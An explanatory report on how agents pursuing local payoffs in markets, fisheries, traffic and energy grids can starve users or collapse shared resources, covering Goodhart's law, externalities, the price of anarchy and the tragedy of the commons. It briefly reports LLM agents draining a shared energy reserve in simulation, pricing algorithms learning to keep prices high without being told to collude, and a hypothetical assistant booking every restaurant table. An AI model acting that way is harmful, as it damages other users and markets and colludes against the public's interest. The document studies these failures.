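# How locally optimising agents in markets, supply chains and grids can bring down the system they share

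## Local payoffs, system outcomes and proxies

Markets, supply chains and power grids consist of many separate decision makers, each pursuing its own goal, such as making a profit, keeping costs down or securing a steady supply. Their choices often serve everyone who depends on the system, but they can also leave people without things the system could have supplied, or cause the market or resource to fail outright. Economists have studied this problem for decades under names such as the tragedy of the commons. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have begun studying it more recently, as AI programs have started to make such choices.

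In one example, four households share an energy reserve. Each has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night, so even if it stores its whole surplus, it is 2.75 kWh short and requests only that amount from the reserve. The reserve starts at 30 kWh and refills each day by rS(1 − S/K), where S is its current level, K is its capacity (60 kWh) and r is a growth rate. The refill is largest when the reserve is half full. With r at 0.611, that maximum is 9.17 kWh a day, but the four households together request 11 kWh, so the reserve has a net loss of a little under 2 kWh on the first night. Below half full, the reserve refills more slowly as it empties, so the loss grows. At 15 kWh, the daily refill is down to 6.9 kWh. If every household keeps requesting exactly 2.75 kWh and nothing else changes, the reserve runs dry on the tenth night.

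The figures come from *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), in which Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues had LLM agents make the four households' decisions. An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that repeatedly observes a situation and acts towards a stated objective. They instructed each model to keep its own electricity service going throughout the run, and warned it that heavy drawing could reduce what the whole group had later. The models could not talk to one another. In 29 of 30 runs at this level of scarcity, with the models set to low reasoning effort, the reserve fell to half a kilowatt-hour or less within 24 rounds.

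The households could have avoided that result by switching off some flexible demand or putting more of their surplus into the reserve. Under a single plan that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed for all four, the reserve never ended a night below its most productive level. The set-up is artificial, since no real battery replenishes itself the way a fish stock does, and the paper presents it as an abstraction. It is still a convenient case for defining terms.

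### The basic terms

An *agent* is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions to pursue an ongoing aim. Its actions change what it and others face next. A shop that reorders stock every week is an agent, and so is a program that reorders for it.

The *local payoff* is what one agent maximises. For their calculations, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each household's round as −(f + ½c), where f is the energy it had to take from the utility grid because the reserve fell short, and c is the demand it switched off. The *system outcome* is the result for everyone who depends on the system, and measuring it requires a stated welfare function. For the reserve, that function is the sum of all four households' scores over all rounds, with later rounds counting somewhat less. A *social planner*, an imagined single decision maker who maximises this sum, is a useful benchmark. Neither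 formula rewards the level of the reserve itself, so a full reserve is worth having only because of the electricity it will supply later.

The household's score differs from the planner's because of an *externality*, a cost or benefit of an agent's action that falls on others and is missing from the agent's own payoff. A kilowatt-hour that one household draws tonight can reduce tomorrow's refill for all four, but the household counts only its own share of that loss. Such externalities are typical of a *common-pool resource*, which many users can draw on and from which whatever one takes is lost to the rest, as with the groundwater under neighbouring farms. *Open access* means that anyone may draw on such a resource without limit or charge, as in a fishery with no licences or quotas.

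A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Where every driver keeps to the left, for example, no driver gains by moving to the right. A *coordination failure* is a bad outcome of separate choices when the same agents could have reached a better one. The emptied reserve is an example, because the planner's calculation shows that the same four households could have kept it going. Not every equilibrium is a coordination failure, and the one on the road is a good outcome. Self-interest alone does not determine whether the reserve survives. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed an approximate equilibrium for households that care only about their own service, the reserve survived if the households gave enough weight to later rounds, and it ran down if they discounted the future more steeply.

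This report distinguishes two kinds of bad outcome. *Starvation* means that some agents or users go without a resource that the system could have supplied. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If a restaurant turns other diners away from a table that then stands empty, those diners suffer starvation, even though the restaurants are still running well. *Collapse* means that the resource or market stops working and does not recover within the period studied. The energy reserve collapses when it reaches zero, because the refill rule gives an empty reserve nothing to grow from. In the experiment, the households never built it back up before the run ended.

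### Goodhart's law

A *proxy* is a quantity that someone optimises in place of the thing they want. *Proxy failure* is the point at which raising the proxy further no longer improves the thing they want, or makes it worse. The best-known statement about proxies comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In a first-person account that a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018),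 he describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation.

Most people know Goodhart's law through a paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It comes from *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, quotes it. Strathern's wording is catchier than Goodhart's, but it also makes a stronger claim because it allows no exceptions. Goodhart said that a regularity tends to collapse under pressure, which leaves room for measures that survive light use.

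*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four ways this happens.

- In the *regressional* variant the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so whoever selects the highest scores also selects for lucky noise. The winners turn out worse than their scores suggest, and no inexact measure escapes this.
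- In the *extremal* variant, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. An instrument that reads wind speed correctly in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm beyond its design limits, so its readings stop being a guide to the damage.
- The *causal* variant arises when the optimiser's own intervention changes the relationship. Someone who builds many windmills where the wind is strong may slow the wind there.
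- In the *adversarial* variant another agent with different goals breaks the link. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, which may not be true, that the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and that people responded by breeding cobras.

The four variants differ in how much harm they do. With regressional error alone, the goal in the simple model still rises with the proxy, but by less than one would expect from the score. In the other three variants, further effort can be useless or harmful. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi note in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that later formal work has tried to distinguish cases where optimising a proxy still helps the goal from those where it hurts.

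### What changes when there are many optimisers

In most of these examples, one regulator pushes on one proxy. When there are many agents, they can cause harm together even if none of them pushes very far. Three of the four households could draw 2.75 kWh each every night indefinitely, because their total of 8.25 kWh is less than the reserve's best refill of 9.17 kWh. A fourth household raises the total to 11 kWh, which exceeds the refill, and any of the four could be counted as the fourth. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes the general problem, in which each agent's influence is below the threshold where optimising the proxy starts to harm the goal, but their combined influence is above it. An engineer who tested one household's program with the reserve to itself would therefore find nothing wrong.

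Discussions of such cases often confuse two situations that call for different remedies. In the first, a designer chose the payoff as a proxy for the system outcome. Suppose the manager of the energy community programs each household's controller to protect that household's supply, assuming that four well-supplied households make a well-supplied community. That assumption fails when energy is scarce, and the proxy fails with it, but she can rewrite the payoff. In the second situation, no designer chose the payoff. Four families bought their own controllers and want their own lights on. The energy flows might be identical to those in the first situation, but no proxy has failed, because none of the families meant its own supply to stand for the community's. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires a goal that the optimiser intends, so Goodhart's law applies to the manager but, as regards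 the community's welfare, not strictly to the families. Nobody can simply rewrite what the families want, though prices, quotas or an agreement among them might still change what they do.

The distinction is less clear than this suggests. Each household presumably wants electricity next month as well as tonight. If it treats tonight's supply as a proxy for lasting supply, and so empties the reserve, it has a small proxy failure of its own. This is part of what Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mean when they call the depletion self-defeating, because the households that drained the reserve later went short.

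The two situations can also occur together. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies statisticians who predict something about people, as with a credit score, from data those people can manipulate at a cost. The score is a designed proxy, and the people who manipulate it are merely self-interested. In the model's equilibrium, the statistician anticipates the manipulation and corrects for it, so nobody gains from it, but everyone still bears the cost. The statistician has no reason to count those costs, so they are an externality too.

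### Miscoordination, conflict or collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds, according to the agents' goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* is failure among agents that share the same goal. In one of their experiments, two language models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One had been trained on the American convention of yielding to the right and the other on an Indian convention of yielding to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. *Conflict* occurs when agents with partly different goals end up with one outcome although another would have been better for some of them and worse for none. *Collusion* is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as sellers jointly keeping prices high.

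By these definitions, the drained reserve is a case of conflict, and Hammond and colleagues give the depletion of a common natural resource as an example. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead connect their result with miscoordination. Their four agents were copies of one model with the same instructions, which may be why the label seemed to fit. But "keep your own service going" refers to a different household for each copy, and every household would prefer that the others cut back. Hammond and colleagues state that symmetric goals are not enough for miscoordination, because two agents who both want the same prize do not share a goal. Miscoordination would be the right word if all four agents had been told to maximise the community's total service and had still drained the reserve. "Coordination failure", as defined above, covers both conflict and miscoordination.

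The choice of label matters in practice. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as capabilities improve, because the agents' aims are at odds with the outcome people want. Collusion also calls for less cooperation, the reverse of the usual remedy, because the problem in a market can be that sellers cooperate too well.

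### Five explanations and three disputes

There are five competing explanations of when local payoffs serve the system and when they wreck it. The most optimistic is that prices can make each agent bear the costs it causes, so that pursuing profit serves the whole system. The second, familiar from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the commons, is that the harm comes from payoffs that leave out costs to others. The third is that agents respond sensibly to signals that reach them late or distorted, as in the *bullwhip effect*, where orders become more variable as they move up a supply chain from the customer to the factory. The fourth is that the designer chose a poor measure and agents did what it rewarded. The fifth is that outcomes depend mostly on the rules that users make and enforce among themselves, which have kept some shared resources in good order.

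People who accept much of this still disagree on three questions. The first is whether more capable agents would avoid the failure or only reach it faster. The second is whether more information would help agents adjust to one another or help them act the same way at the same time when they should not. The third is how closely real markets, supply chains and grids resemble simulations like the energy reserve, which provide much of the recent evidence on AI agents.

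## The case that local payoffs serve the system

The households in the energy reserve pay nothing for what they draw, whereas in most markets an agent that wants more of something scarce has to pay more for it, and so has a reason to leave some for others. Many economists therefore expect separate local payoffs to produce a good outcome for the system wherever prices work properly, and look for a missing or distorted price when the outcome is bad.

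### Prices as information

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the main problem of an economy is how to use knowledge that is spread among many people. A planner who knew every resource, technique and wish could calculate the best use of everything, but nobody knows all this. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of opportunities that will be gone next week. Statistics leave out this kind of knowledge because they lump together things that differ in place, time and quality. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions, and he thought they could learn enough from prices to fit their plans to everyone else's.

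In Hayek's example, if a source of tin disappears or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers who see the higher price use less tin or switch to a substitute, which then becomes scarcer too, and the adjustment spreads through the economy. Tens of thousands of people economise on tin, although only a handful know why it is scarce. Hayek called the price system "a system of telecommunications", in which producers watch a few pointers as an engineer watches dials. A price that rose as the energy reserve fell would give the four households a similar signal, and none of them would need to understand the refill rule.

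Hayek wrote that the adjustments are probably never perfect and that prices work less well as they become more rigid, but he was impressed that people move in the right direction at all. He also distrusted the mathematical case for markets because it usually assumes that people already know the relevant facts. He considered it only a useful preliminary to studying how they learn them.

### The first welfare theorem

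The mathematical case rests on the first welfare theorem, according to which every *competitive equilibrium* is *Pareto efficient* if certain conditions hold. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and trades at which everyone does as well as they can at those prices, and supply matches demand for every good. It is Pareto efficient if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

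The proof is short when people only trade goods that already exist. Suppose some other way of sharing out the same goods would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, Ann's new bundle must cost more than she could afford, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as they could afford. If it cost less, they could have bought it and a little more, and been better off. Added together, the new bundles would cost more than all the goods that people started with. But they consist of the same goods at the same prices, so no such improvement exists. Economists have extended the argument to firms that maximise profit.

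The conditions matter more for this subject than the proof does.

- **Complete markets.** Everything people care about has a market and a price, including goods at future dates and in particular circumstances. Electricity on a windless January evening counts as a separate good from electricity on a windy one.
- **Price-taking.** No buyer or seller can move the price. A power company that can raise the price by shutting down one of its plants violates this condition.
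- **No externalities.** A factory that pollutes a river without paying for the damage violates this condition.
- **No private information that matters to a trade.** A seller who alone knows that a used car is faulty violates this condition.

Real markets never meet all four conditions exactly. In 1986 the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that when markets are incomplete or information is imperfect, the equilibrium is generally inefficient, and a government that knew no more than the traders could, in principle, improve on it.

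Even when all the conditions hold, some people can go without. Suppose 10 kWh of electricity is for sale on a cold night. One household buys all of it to heat a swimming pool, and the family next door gets none because it has no money and nothing to sell. Giving that family even 1 kWh would make the pool cooler and its owner slightly worse off, so the outcome is Pareto efficient. It is also a case of starvation, because the system could have supplied the family.

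Defenders of markets answer with the second welfare theorem. Under somewhat stronger conditions, a government can reach any Pareto efficient outcome by redistributing what people own and then letting them trade. On this view, the government should give the family money and leave the price of electricity alone. But the transfers must not change how people behave, as a payment that shrinks when someone earns more would. To set them properly, the government would need detailed information about individuals that it does not have, so Hayek's problem of dispersed knowledge also applies to this defence of markets.

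### The price of anarchy

The first welfare theorem gives no estimate of the damage when a condition fails. Computer scientists measure it with the *price of anarchy*, which is the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A ratio of 1 means that separate choices add nothing to the total cost. Road traffic is the standard case, because drivers choose their own routes without bearing the delays they cause others.

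In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou described two roads between the same two places. In the usual modern version, the wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do. Because the narrow road is never slower than the wide one, and is faster if any drivers stay off it, everyone takes it at equilibrium and the average journey lasts one hour.

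If a planner sends a share x of the drivers down the narrow road, the average travel time in hours is x · x + (1 − x) · 1, or 1 − x + x². This is lowest at x = ½, where it is ¾ of an hour. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 divided by ¾, or 4/3. Under the planner's arrangement, half the drivers still take an hour and the other half save 30 minutes, so the equilibrium was not even Pareto efficient. It fails the condition that there be no externalities. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, give externalities as the general reason why drivers' own choices do not minimise travel time. If each driver paid for the delay they caused others, as under a corrective tax, the drivers would split evenly without a planner.

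Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that no network does worse than Pigou's example when delays are linear, meaning that each road takes ax + b hours for traffic x. Total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum, however large the network, so a perfect planner could save at most a quarter of the time that drivers spend on the road. Correa and colleagues describe the finding as a welcome surprise. It supports leaving agents to their own choices, because it holds even though every driver ignores the delay they cause others.

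The bound depends on delays being linear. Suppose the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, so that it stays fast until it is nearly full and then jams. Everyone still uses it and takes an hour. A planner who diverted about a fifth of the drivers would cut the average to about 0.28 hours, so the ratio is roughly 3.5. With higher powers, the ratio grows without limit. Systems with a tipping point, such as the energy reserve that can supply three households indefinitely but runs out with four, resemble this case more than the linear one. For any delays that never fall as traffic rises, Roughgarden and Tardos proved only a weaker result, that drivers who choose their own routes spend no more time in total than twice as many drivers would under the best possible routing.

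These results also assume that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. If there are only a few users, all of the same size and each confined to one route, the worst ratio for linear delays rises to 2.5. Prices can lower the ratio. In one model where the owners of a network's links compete by charging for their use, every equilibrium is optimal, provided that no owner has a monopoly and that the delay on each link is proportional to its traffic.

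### Braess's paradox

Adding capacity to a network can make every user worse off. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered this in 1968. Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) published his paper in English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*.

Suppose 4,000 drivers want to get from Start to End. The route through town A begins with a road that takes T/100 minutes when T cars use it and ends with a road that always takes 45 minutes. The route through town B has a 45-minute road first and a T/100 road second. The drivers split evenly, so everyone takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

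Now the authorities open a link from A to B that takes almost no time. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, the road from Start to A takes 40 minutes, while the road from Start to B takes 45. Likewise, the road from B to End takes at most 40 minutes, while the road from A to End takes 45. Each driver's fastest route is therefore Start, A, B, End, whatever the others do. All 4,000 take it, and each journey lasts 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.

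Each driver is already on the fastest route available, since going back to an old route would take 85 minutes. They would all arrive sooner if they agreed to ignore the link. But a driver who broke the agreement would finish in about 40 minutes while the others took 65, so someone would have to enforce it.

The harm depends on the amount of traffic. With fewer than 3,000 cars on these roads, the link saves everyone time. Between 3,000 and 9,000 cars it costs everyone time, and above 9,000 nobody uses it. With 4,000 cars, a planner would keep the link open but send only 500 of them over it, which gives an average trip of 64.7 minutes. The price of anarchy is then about 1.24, within the limit of 4/3 for linear delays.

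In 2012 researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization used computer models to show that a similar effect could occur in power grids with decentralised generation. This is weaker evidence against local payoffs than it may seem, because electric current follows physical laws and does not make choices. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a version of the effect without agents, in which a weight hangs from springs and strings, and cutting a taut string makes the weight rise.

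### When AI agents trade for people

If AI agents buy, sell and negotiate for people, markets could move closer to the conditions of the welfare theorem or further from them. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect the agents to sharply cut transaction costs, the costs of using a market, such as finding prices, negotiating terms and checking that the other side keeps its word. Many people choose the wrong phone contract because they misjudge how much they will use their phones, and phone companies profit from the error. An agent that knew its user's habits could choose better. It could also compare far more offers than a person has time for and negotiate with many sellers at once. If demand then moved towards better products, sellers would learn more about what people want, much as Hayek described.

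Low bargaining costs might even help with externalities. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can bargain to an efficient outcome despite an externality if it is clear who owns what and bargaining costs little. If the households' agents had agreed rights to the energy reserve, they could pay one another to draw less. In the experiment, they had no such rights and could not communicate.

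Lower costs also create problems. When an AI agent can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, applicants send many more of them. Employers then spend more on screening and find it harder to pick the right person. Each applicant adds to the congestion and ignores the effect on everyone else, like a driver on Pigou's narrow road. Shahidi and colleagues also expect some firms to respond to well-informed agents by making their prices harder to compare, and platforms to start charging for actions that used to be free. The internet company Cloudflare, for example, already lets website owners charge AI agents that crawl their pages. Shahidi and colleagues consider whether people gain overall an empirical question. Researchers have begun to study it in experiments such as Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which LLM agents trade.

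Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, raise a central problem for Hayek's argument. An AI agent can only approximate what its user wants, so it will sometimes buy the wrong things. Prices can still reflect what people want if each buyer is small and the agents' errors are independent and average zero. Suppose 10,000 agents each misjudge the right amount to spend on a product by about 10%. If their errors are independent, total demand is off by only about 0.1%. If all 10,000 are copies of one model that overrates the product, total demand can be off by the full 10%, and the model's bias then distorts the price for everyone who relies on it.

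Copying could also make the economy more fragile, because identical agents may fail at the same time. Hadfield and Koh cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when share values fell by about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made the crash worse. They also cite laboratory and field evidence that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Such pricing would violate the price-taking condition.

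### The test for critics

An emptied reserve or a failed market cannot refute the first welfare theorem, because its defenders can always reply that one of the theorem's conditions did not hold. That reply is informative only if they can identify the condition and show independently that it failed. Anyone who blames a collapse on self-interest should likewise be able to name the missing condition, because self-interest is also present in markets that work well. If every condition held and the market was in equilibrium, nobody could have prevented the collapse without making someone worse off.

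The test misses some failures because the theorem describes markets in equilibrium and doesn't apply to a system that breaks down before reaching it. Defenders can reply that some field studies find little of the bullwhip effect in real supply chains, but that argument rests on the studies alone.

Identifying the failed condition is also not enough to choose a remedy. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one condition for efficiency fails and cannot be repaired, meeting the others more fully can make the outcome worse. For instance, if fish are free to anyone who catches them, a better market for selling fish may only deplete stocks faster.

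In the case of the energy reserve, the condition that failed was the absence of externalities, as on Pigou's roads.

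## The case that payoffs leave out costs to others

An agent whose actions harm others keeps the whole gain and bears only part of the loss. According to the second explanation, this alone can ruin a shared resource, even if every agent is sensible and knows exactly what is happening.

### Hardin's pasture and Gordon's fishery

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets all the money when he sells it, which Hardin counts as a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from the added overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals, and Hardin concludes that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". In the reverse case of pollution, a factory owner would pay the whole cost of cleaning up the factory's waste but suffers only a share of the harm from dumping it.

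Economists had made a similar argument about fishing in the 1950s. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that Hardin doesn't mention Scott Gordon or Anthony Scott, who usually get the credit for it. Gordon began with fieldwork, surveying the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island in Canada in 1951. The number of lobster fishermen and traps there had grown substantially, but the catch had not risen in years. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, trace how he moved from this survey to a general theory.

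Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, attributed most of the problems in fisheries to a lack of *rent*, the amount by which a catch's sale price exceeds the cost of landing it. A fisherman deciding whether to join a fishery looks at the average catch per boat, because he can expect to land that much himself. He has no reason to care that the boats already there would otherwise have caught some of his fish. Boats therefore keep arriving until the average catch only just covers the cost of a boat, which leaves no surplus. Gordon thought this explained why fishermen were not wealthy even though the sea was rich in fish.

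A fisherman who foresees overfishing cannot prevent it alone. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, quotes a 1919 report on overfishing in Alaska by two American government biologists. They wrote that whatever fish one canner spared for spawning, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans".

### A worked example

Suppose several families share a pasture. Family i keeps x_i units of livestock, where a unit might be ten sheep, and the families keep X units in total. Each unit earns its owner 12 − X, which falls as X rises because each animal gets less grass. Family i therefore earns x_i(12 − X).

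A single owner of all the livestock would choose X to maximise X(12 − X), which is zero at X = 0 and X = 12 and peaks halfway between them. At X = 6, each unit earns 6 and the total payoff is 36.

Now suppose n families decide separately and livestock is finely divisible. An extra unit earns its owner 12 − X but lowers the earnings of every unit already on the pasture by 1, for a total loss of X, of which family i bears only x_i. The family keeps adding livestock until its gain equals its share of the loss, so 12 − X = x_i. Every family faces the same condition, so they all keep the same amount x, and X = nx. Substituting gives 12 − nx = x, so x = 12/(n + 1). The total is 12n/(n + 1), each unit earns 12/(n + 1), and the total payoff is their product, 144n/(n + 1)².

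| Families | Each keeps | Total kept | Each unit earns | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |

With five families, each bears a fifth of the loss it causes. Each is in the position of Hardin's herdsman, except that his gain stays at nearly +1 however crowded the pasture is, while a family's gain shrinks as the pasture fills. A fixed number of families therefore stops adding livestock before reaching 12 units, at which livestock would earn nothing. Under open access, newcomers keep arriving as long as a unit earns anything, so the total payoff falls towards zero, as in Gordon's fishery.

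Each family has a reason to break an agreement to hold back. If two families agree on 3 units each, each earns 18. If one then goes up to 4.5 units, it earns 20.25 and the other's earnings fall to 13.5.

### Charging for the harm

A regulator can make each family bear the whole loss it causes by charging for every unit of livestock. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. The right charge equals the harm that one more unit does to the other families when the total is at its best level, which is 6 units. Each of the n families then keeps 6/n units, and the others keep 6(n − 1)/n between them. One more unit lowers the value of each of those units by 1, so the charge is 6(n − 1)/n, or 4.8 for five families.

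With a charge of t, family i earns x_i(12 − t − X). Replacing 12 with 12 − t in the calculation above gives a total of n(12 − t)/(n + 1). For five families and a charge of 4.8, the total is 5 × 7.2/6 = 6, which is the best total.

The families may still hate the charge, because each earned 4 before it and has only 1.44 left after paying. If the regulator returns the money in equal sums, regardless of how much livestock each family keeps, each ends up with 7.2. Hardin liked taxes of this kind and gave the parking meter as an example, but he insisted on calling them coercion. He recommended only coercion that most of the people affected had agreed to, and they are more likely to agree if they get the money back.

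To set the charge exactly, the regulator must know how quickly the pasture deteriorates, what livestock is worth and how many families there are, and she must be able to count the animals. If she bases the charge on the harm she measures today, she will set it too high. With five families and no charge, one family's extra unit harms the 8 units that the others keep, so she observes a harm of 8. If she charges 8, the total drops to 3⅓ units, well below the best level. Even so, the total payoff, including the money she collects, is about 29, compared with 20 under no charge. In this example, any charge below 9.6, twice the correct one, is better than none.

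She could instead issue permits for 6 units and let the families trade them. She would still need to know the best total, but trading would set the price of a permit. Parent and colleagues credit Gordon's argument with leading fisheries managers to introduce tradable quotas.

### Bargaining over rights

Coase's alternative is to settle who owns what and let the owners bargain. Suppose two families each hold rights to keep 4 units, the number they would keep anyway. Each unit earns 4, so each family earns 16. If the second family sells half its rights to the first, and the first leaves them unused, the total falls to 6 units and each unit earns 6. The first family's earnings rise by 8, to 24, while the second's fall by 4, to 12. Any payment between 4 and 8 leaves both better off, and the regulator doesn't have to calculate anything.

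With five families, each holding a right to 2 units, bargaining is harder. If one family pays another to give up a unit, every remaining unit earns 3 instead of 2. Before the payment, the buyer gains 2 and the seller loses 1, so any payment between 1 and 2 leaves both better off. But the other three families also gain 2 each without paying, so each family would rather let others make the deal. All five could sign a single contract, though one family might then hold out for a larger share.

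Bargaining cannot work under open access, because a newcomer can take whatever the others have paid to leave in place. Karpoff therefore traces the problem to rights that exclude nobody, and reports Scott's 1955 solution of giving one owner the whole fishery. A sole owner of the pasture would keep 6 units and earn 36. But the other families would have no livestock, and would get nothing from the pasture unless the owner bought them out or hired them. It therefore matters a great deal to them who receives the rights, even if the total is the same.

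### How a stock runs down

The example assumes that the pasture is as good next year as it was this year. The biologist Milner Schaefer dropped that assumption for fisheries in 1957, when he added the growth of the fish population to Gordon's equations. Gordon had assumed that more fishing always increases the catch at least a little, but in what economists now call the Gordon–Schaefer model, too much fishing reduces it.

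A fish stock S grows by the same rule as the energy reserve, rS(1 − S/K) a year, where r is the growth rate and K is the largest stock the waters can support. Growth peaks at rK/4, when S is K/2. If K is 1,000 tonnes and r is 0.4, the largest catch the stock can replace is 100 tonnes a year, when the stock is 500 tonnes.

If the fleet instead takes 105 tonnes every year from a stock that starts at 500 tonnes, the stock shrinks by 5 tonnes in the first year. As with the energy reserve, it then shrinks by a little more each year.

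- After 10 years, 447 tonnes are left.
- After 20 years, 366 tonnes are left.
- After 30 years, 117 tonnes are left.
- In year 32 the stock runs out.

For the first decade the fleet lands 5% more than the sustainable maximum, but the stock shrinks by only about a tenth, which a manager could easily mistake for a counting error. Real counts can be wrong by much more, as Canada's were before its cod stocks collapsed in the early 1990s. If the fleet took 95 tonnes, the stock would settle at about 612 tonnes and would recover from any setback that left at least 388. Taking 105 tonnes eventually wipes out the stock, so the manager has much less room for error than the regulator of the pasture, who could misjudge her charge badly and still do some good.

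However, a fleet usually catches less as fish become scarce, and that can prevent a collapse. Suppose each boat catches 1% of the stock a year, and its running costs equal the price of 3 tonnes of fish. Once the stock has adjusted to the number of boats, the results are as follows, with profit in tonnes of fish.

| | Boats | Stock | Yearly catch | Fleet's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 14 | 650 | 91 | 49 |
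| Highest catch | 20 | 500 | 100 | 40 |
| Open access | 28 | 300 | 84 | 0 |

With E boats, each makes a profit of 7 − E/4, so the fishery works like the pasture with different numbers. A 21st boat would earn its owner 1.75 but reduce the other 20 boats' combined profit by 5. Under open access, twice as many boats fish as under the most profitable plan, and they catch fewer fish in total. The stock still holds steady at 300 tonnes because no further boat can cover its costs.

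That steady but worthless fishery is Karpoff's main evidence against Hardin. Karpoff argues that the real loss is the value users waste in competing for a resource, and that Hardin mistook the resource's exhaustion for that loss. He also objects that Hardin blamed population growth, when two users are enough to cause waste. Both points hold in the worked example, where two families lose 4 of the possible 36. But eleven families lose 25, so Hardin had good reason to worry about the number of users.

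The economist Partha Dasgupta was harsher, writing in a 1982 book that it would be hard to find another passage as short and famous as Hardin's with so many errors. According to Akao and Sorger (2012), in *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, he objected that a herdsman pays some costs himself, and that if these rise quickly with the size of his herd, the herds stop growing before the pasture is ruined. The fishery shows how much these costs matter. If boats cost half as much to run, open access would leave only 150 tonnes of fish, and 34 boats would land 51 tonnes a year. If boats cost nothing to run, the fleet would keep growing until no fish were left.

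### When users plan ahead

Hardin's herdsmen and Gordon's fishermen do not consider next year. In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) modelled two countries that do, each allowing for what the other will catch. In the standard version, as Alderborn and Marín-Solano describe it, the stock grows by a power rule and each country values the logarithm of its catch, so a 10% cut hurts it equally whether the catch is large or small.

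Suppose that a quantity S of fish left in the water grows to √S by the next year, on a scale where 1 is the level without fishing. Let d be the weight that each country gives to next year relative to this one. A joint manager would leave a share d/2 of the fish in the water each year, but two rivals together leave only d/(4 − d), because each expects the other to take part of whatever it leaves. With d = 0.9, the shares are 45% and 29%, and under this growth rule the stock settles at the same percentages of its natural level. Each rival catches about 17% less a year than it would under joint management, but the fish survive. With d = 0.5, the countries care less about next year and the rivals leave only 14%, which makes the stock smaller but still does not wipe it out.

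The survival of the fish depends heavily on the growth rule. Under the square-root rule, a stock at 1% of its natural level would recover to 10% in a year if nobody fished. Few real fish stocks could recover that fast. In 1998, Gerhard Sorger studied a more general class of games and found conditions under which two equilibria exist, one that preserves the resource and one in which everyone takes as much as possible and soon exhausts it. The theory does not determine which of the two a given group will reach.

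Self-interested users can even take too little. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, found an equilibrium of this kind in games like Levhari and Mirman's. It might arise if, for example, each user expects the others to take as much as they can once the stock drops below a high level, and so never lets it drop that far. The users' payoffs were still always lower than they could have been. If users can also react to one another's past catches, they can threaten to overfish if others do. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, gives conditions under which such threats lead to an efficient outcome.

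Akao and Sorger go further and prove that almost any smooth path of the resource, sustainable or not, can be an equilibrium of some game that meets standard assumptions. This weakens Hardin's argument less than it might seem to, because the proof chooses the users' preferences to fit the path and also needs very impatient users if the stock changes abruptly. They also mention a model in which the users preserve the resource in equilibrium even though running it down would maximise their joint payoff, so an exhausted resource does not prove that anyone ignored a cost to others.

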